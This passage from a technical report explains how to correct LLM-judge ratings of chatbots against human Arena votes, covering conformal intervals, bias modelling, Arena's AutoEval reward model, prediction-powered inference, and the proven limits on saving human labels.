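A developer can't tell from an average error how far to trust the rating of one new chatbot, so Kargi and Salinas calculate a range that should, 90% of the time, contain the rating human voters would give that chatbot. They use conformal prediction, a method that bases the range on the judge's past errors.

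The method starts with older chatbots that have both a human rating and a judge's rating. For each one, the evaluator divides the judge's error by the standard error of the judge's rating, which is estimated by resampling that chatbot's battles. With 27 older chatbots, the evaluator takes the 26th smallest result. If that result is 4 and the standard error for a new chatbot is 10 points, the new chatbot's range is its judge's rating plus or minus 40 points.

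If the new chatbot resembles the older ones, its result is equally likely to fall in any of the 28 places among theirs. The chance that it is no larger than their 26th smallest is therefore at least 26/28, or about 93%, which meets the 90% target.

The median range was between 132 and 261 points wide before the correction, depending on the judge, and between 74 and 143 afterwards. The corrected ranges contained the human rating 92% to 96% of the time. Even the narrowest are about seven times as wide as the gap between first and fifth place in the Arena snapshot, so they can show roughly where a chatbot ranks but not which one leads.

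The guarantee fails if new chatbots or requests differ too much from the old ones. When the researchers reused the error multiplier from one set of Arena battles, the ranges contained the human rating only 71% of the time on a newer set and 82% of the time on the French votes. Recalculating the multiplier with human ratings from the new data brought both figures back to about 94%.

A more realistic test applied ranges calculated from chatbots that appeared before a certain date in May 2025 to chatbots that appeared later. The corrected ranges contained the human rating 93% of the time, compared with 78% for the uncorrected ones. The later chatbots appeared within a fairly short period, so the result may not hold for a new generation. The 90% target is also an average over all chatbots, and the ranges may miss more often for the strongest.

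### Correcting for style as well as scale

A single β can't remove a judge's preference for one chatbot's style. If a judge likes long answers more than voters do, a chatbot that writes long answers will still score too high.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, correct for both problems. They assume that a judge prefers chatbot i to chatbot j with probability

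P(judge prefers i) = 1 / (1 + e^−(c × (θi − θj) + h))

Here θ is a chatbot's strength according to human voters. The number c measures how strongly the judge responds to a difference in strength, so if c is 1.4, a 100-point gap looks like 140 points to the judge. The term h is the judge's bias, which depends on features of the two answers such as length and formatting. The method learns c and h from older chatbots that have both human votes and judge verdicts, then uses c and h to estimate a new chatbot's human rating from judge verdicts alone. On Chatbot Arena data, it had the smallest errors of the methods the team compared.

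The method still assumes that the judge will treat the new chatbot as it treated older ones with similar answers. If the judge favours a chatbot for a reason the measured features miss, such as a resemblance to the judge's own writing, that bias remains in the rating. More judge verdicts can't remove the uncertainty in the human ratings of the older chatbots.

An evaluator can't make this kind of correction from judge verdicts alone, because a judge that often chooses longer answers may be responding to their length or to their content. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) recommends using a few trusted labels to test for each bias before correcting it. Of the fifteen judges in the paper, the cheap ones strongly favoured longer answers and the most capable ones did not, so a correction that improves one judge's accuracy could reduce another's.

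### A model trained on Arena votes

Arena launched its AutoEval scores on July 30, 2026, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). The scores come from the reward model described earlier rather than from a general-purpose judge. Arena trained that model on its own voters' choices.

To rate a new chatbot, Arena takes real requests that other chatbots have already answered on the site and has the new one answer them too. The reward model scores both answers, and a softmax turns the two scores into a probability. With two answers, this is the same as

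P(A is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Kargi and Salinas use this formula with β equal to 1. The reward model's scores have no fixed range such as one to ten, so training can set their scale to match the votes. Arena then combines these fractional votes on the new chatbot with human votes on the others and calculates a rating as usual. The process takes less than an hour.

For its main test, Arena trained AutoEval on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate chatbots released later. Its ratings had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the ratings from human votes. AutoEval picked the better of two chatbots more than 90% of the time when their human ratings were over 10 points apart, and every time when they were over 15 points apart. A 10-point lead means winning only 51.4% of battles. Below 5 points, the chatbots couldn't be told apart even from the human votes.

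This is the strongest published evidence that a model can predict Arena's ranking, because the chatbots in the test were newer than the training data. Arena doesn't report an average error in points, so we can't compare AutoEval's error directly with the 17.9 points above. AutoEval may also become less accurate between training runs, since voters' expectations change and new chatbots differ in subtler ways.

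Arena has a commercial interest in the result. Its paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). Few other organisations could repeat the approach, because it needs a very large collection of recent votes.

### Correcting many verdicts with a few human votes

An evaluator who can collect some votes on the new chatbot doesn't have to assume that it resembles older ones. The judge grades a large number of battles, people vote on a small random sample of them, and the sample shows how far the judge is off:

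corrected win rate = judge's win rate on all battles + (human win rate − judge's win rate on the sample)

Suppose a judge gives chatbot X a win rate of 68% over 10,000 battles. People vote on a sample of 400 similar battles, where the judge gives X 67% and the human votes give it 60%. The judge's win rate is 7 percentage points too high on the sample, so the corrected win rate is 61%.

This method, called prediction-powered inference, gives the right answer on average even if the judge is badly biased. Its precision depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the votes. If ρ is the correlation between the two, unlimited judge verdicts can make each human vote worth at most

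1 / (1 − ρ²)

votes. With a correlation of 0.5, the 400 votes are worth 533, and the standard error falls from 2.4 to 2.1 percentage points. With a correlation of 0.9, they would be worth about 2,100. To achieve this, the method gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative. If they are useless, it ignores them and relies on the human votes.

The same correction works for Bradley-Terry ratings. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Yosef and colleagues, 2024), which is unrelated to Arena's AutoEval, tested it on 3,355 MT-Bench comparisons that had verdicts from both humans and GPT-4. Adding GPT-4's verdicts helped as much as collecting 20% to 25% more human votes. GPT-4 is an old judge, but newer judges agree with people on MT-Bench only slightly more often.

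The simple version of the method requires a random sample, but leaderboards rarely collect votes at random. For example, they may show new or closely matched chatbots more often. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by giving more weight to votes on pairs that the leaderboard rarely shows. If one pair is a tenth as likely to appear as another, each vote on it counts ten times as much. In simulations, this method cut the cost of an evaluation by up to 53% without losing precision. The paper also proves that random sampling of pairs is still necessary when the judge is imperfect.

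Human votes can be scarce even on Arena. Sargent and colleagues point out that in October 2026 its mathematics leaderboard had so few votes that the top chatbot's true rank could have been anywhere from 1st to 29th.

### The limit on saving human votes

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no better than the chatbot it judges can replace at most half of the human labels. In their proof, each answer is either good or bad, and the judge's accuracy is how often it classifies answers correctly. If that accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than the share of the chatbot's answers that are good, then ρ² can't exceed 0.5, and each human label counts for at most two with the judge's help.

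Suppose a chatbot gives 90 good answers and 10 bad ones, and the judge makes 10 mistakes. In the most useful case, the judge rejects all 10 bad answers but also 10 good ones. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the human labels is then 0.44, so each human label is as useful as 1.8 labels without the judge. A judge that approved every answer would also be right 90% of the time, but its verdicts wouldn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

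The condition fits questions with correct answers better than it fits chat. In a comparison between chatbots, the "score" is a win rate, and a strong chatbot may win only 60% of its battles against other strong ones. A judge that agrees with 75% of votes is above that figure, so the proof doesn't apply. The formula for the value of a vote still does, and it often gives a lower limit. If two chatbots are evenly matched and the judge's errors are symmetrical, then

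ρ = 2 × agreement − 1

If a judge agrees with 75% of votes, the correlation is 0.5 and each vote is worth 1.33 votes. For each vote to be worth two, agreement would have to be about 85%. Kargi and Salinas tested eight judges, which agreed with 72% to 78% of votes when both the judge and the voter chose a winner. At those rates, each vote would be worth roughly 1.2 to 1.4 votes.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the limit for GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench. It was below two for all six chatbots and close to two for some. These figures are best cases that assume an unlimited supply of judge verdicts.

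A judge can save more labels if judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the chatbot, the limit on the saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. Training a specialised judge on plentiful human data can achieve this, and Arena's reward model may be an example. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts also helped on a multiple-choice test, but the saving was still less than a factor of two when the chatbot was stronger than the judge.

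The proof of this limit covers only methods that give the right answer on average whatever mistakes the judge makes. The correction by Kargi and Salinas falls outside it because it assumes that the judge's mistakes on a new chatbot will resemble its mistakes on older ones. That assumption lets the correction work without votes on the new chatbot. But if the judge rates the new chatbot unusually favorably, the correction won't detect the error, while a random sample of human votes can.
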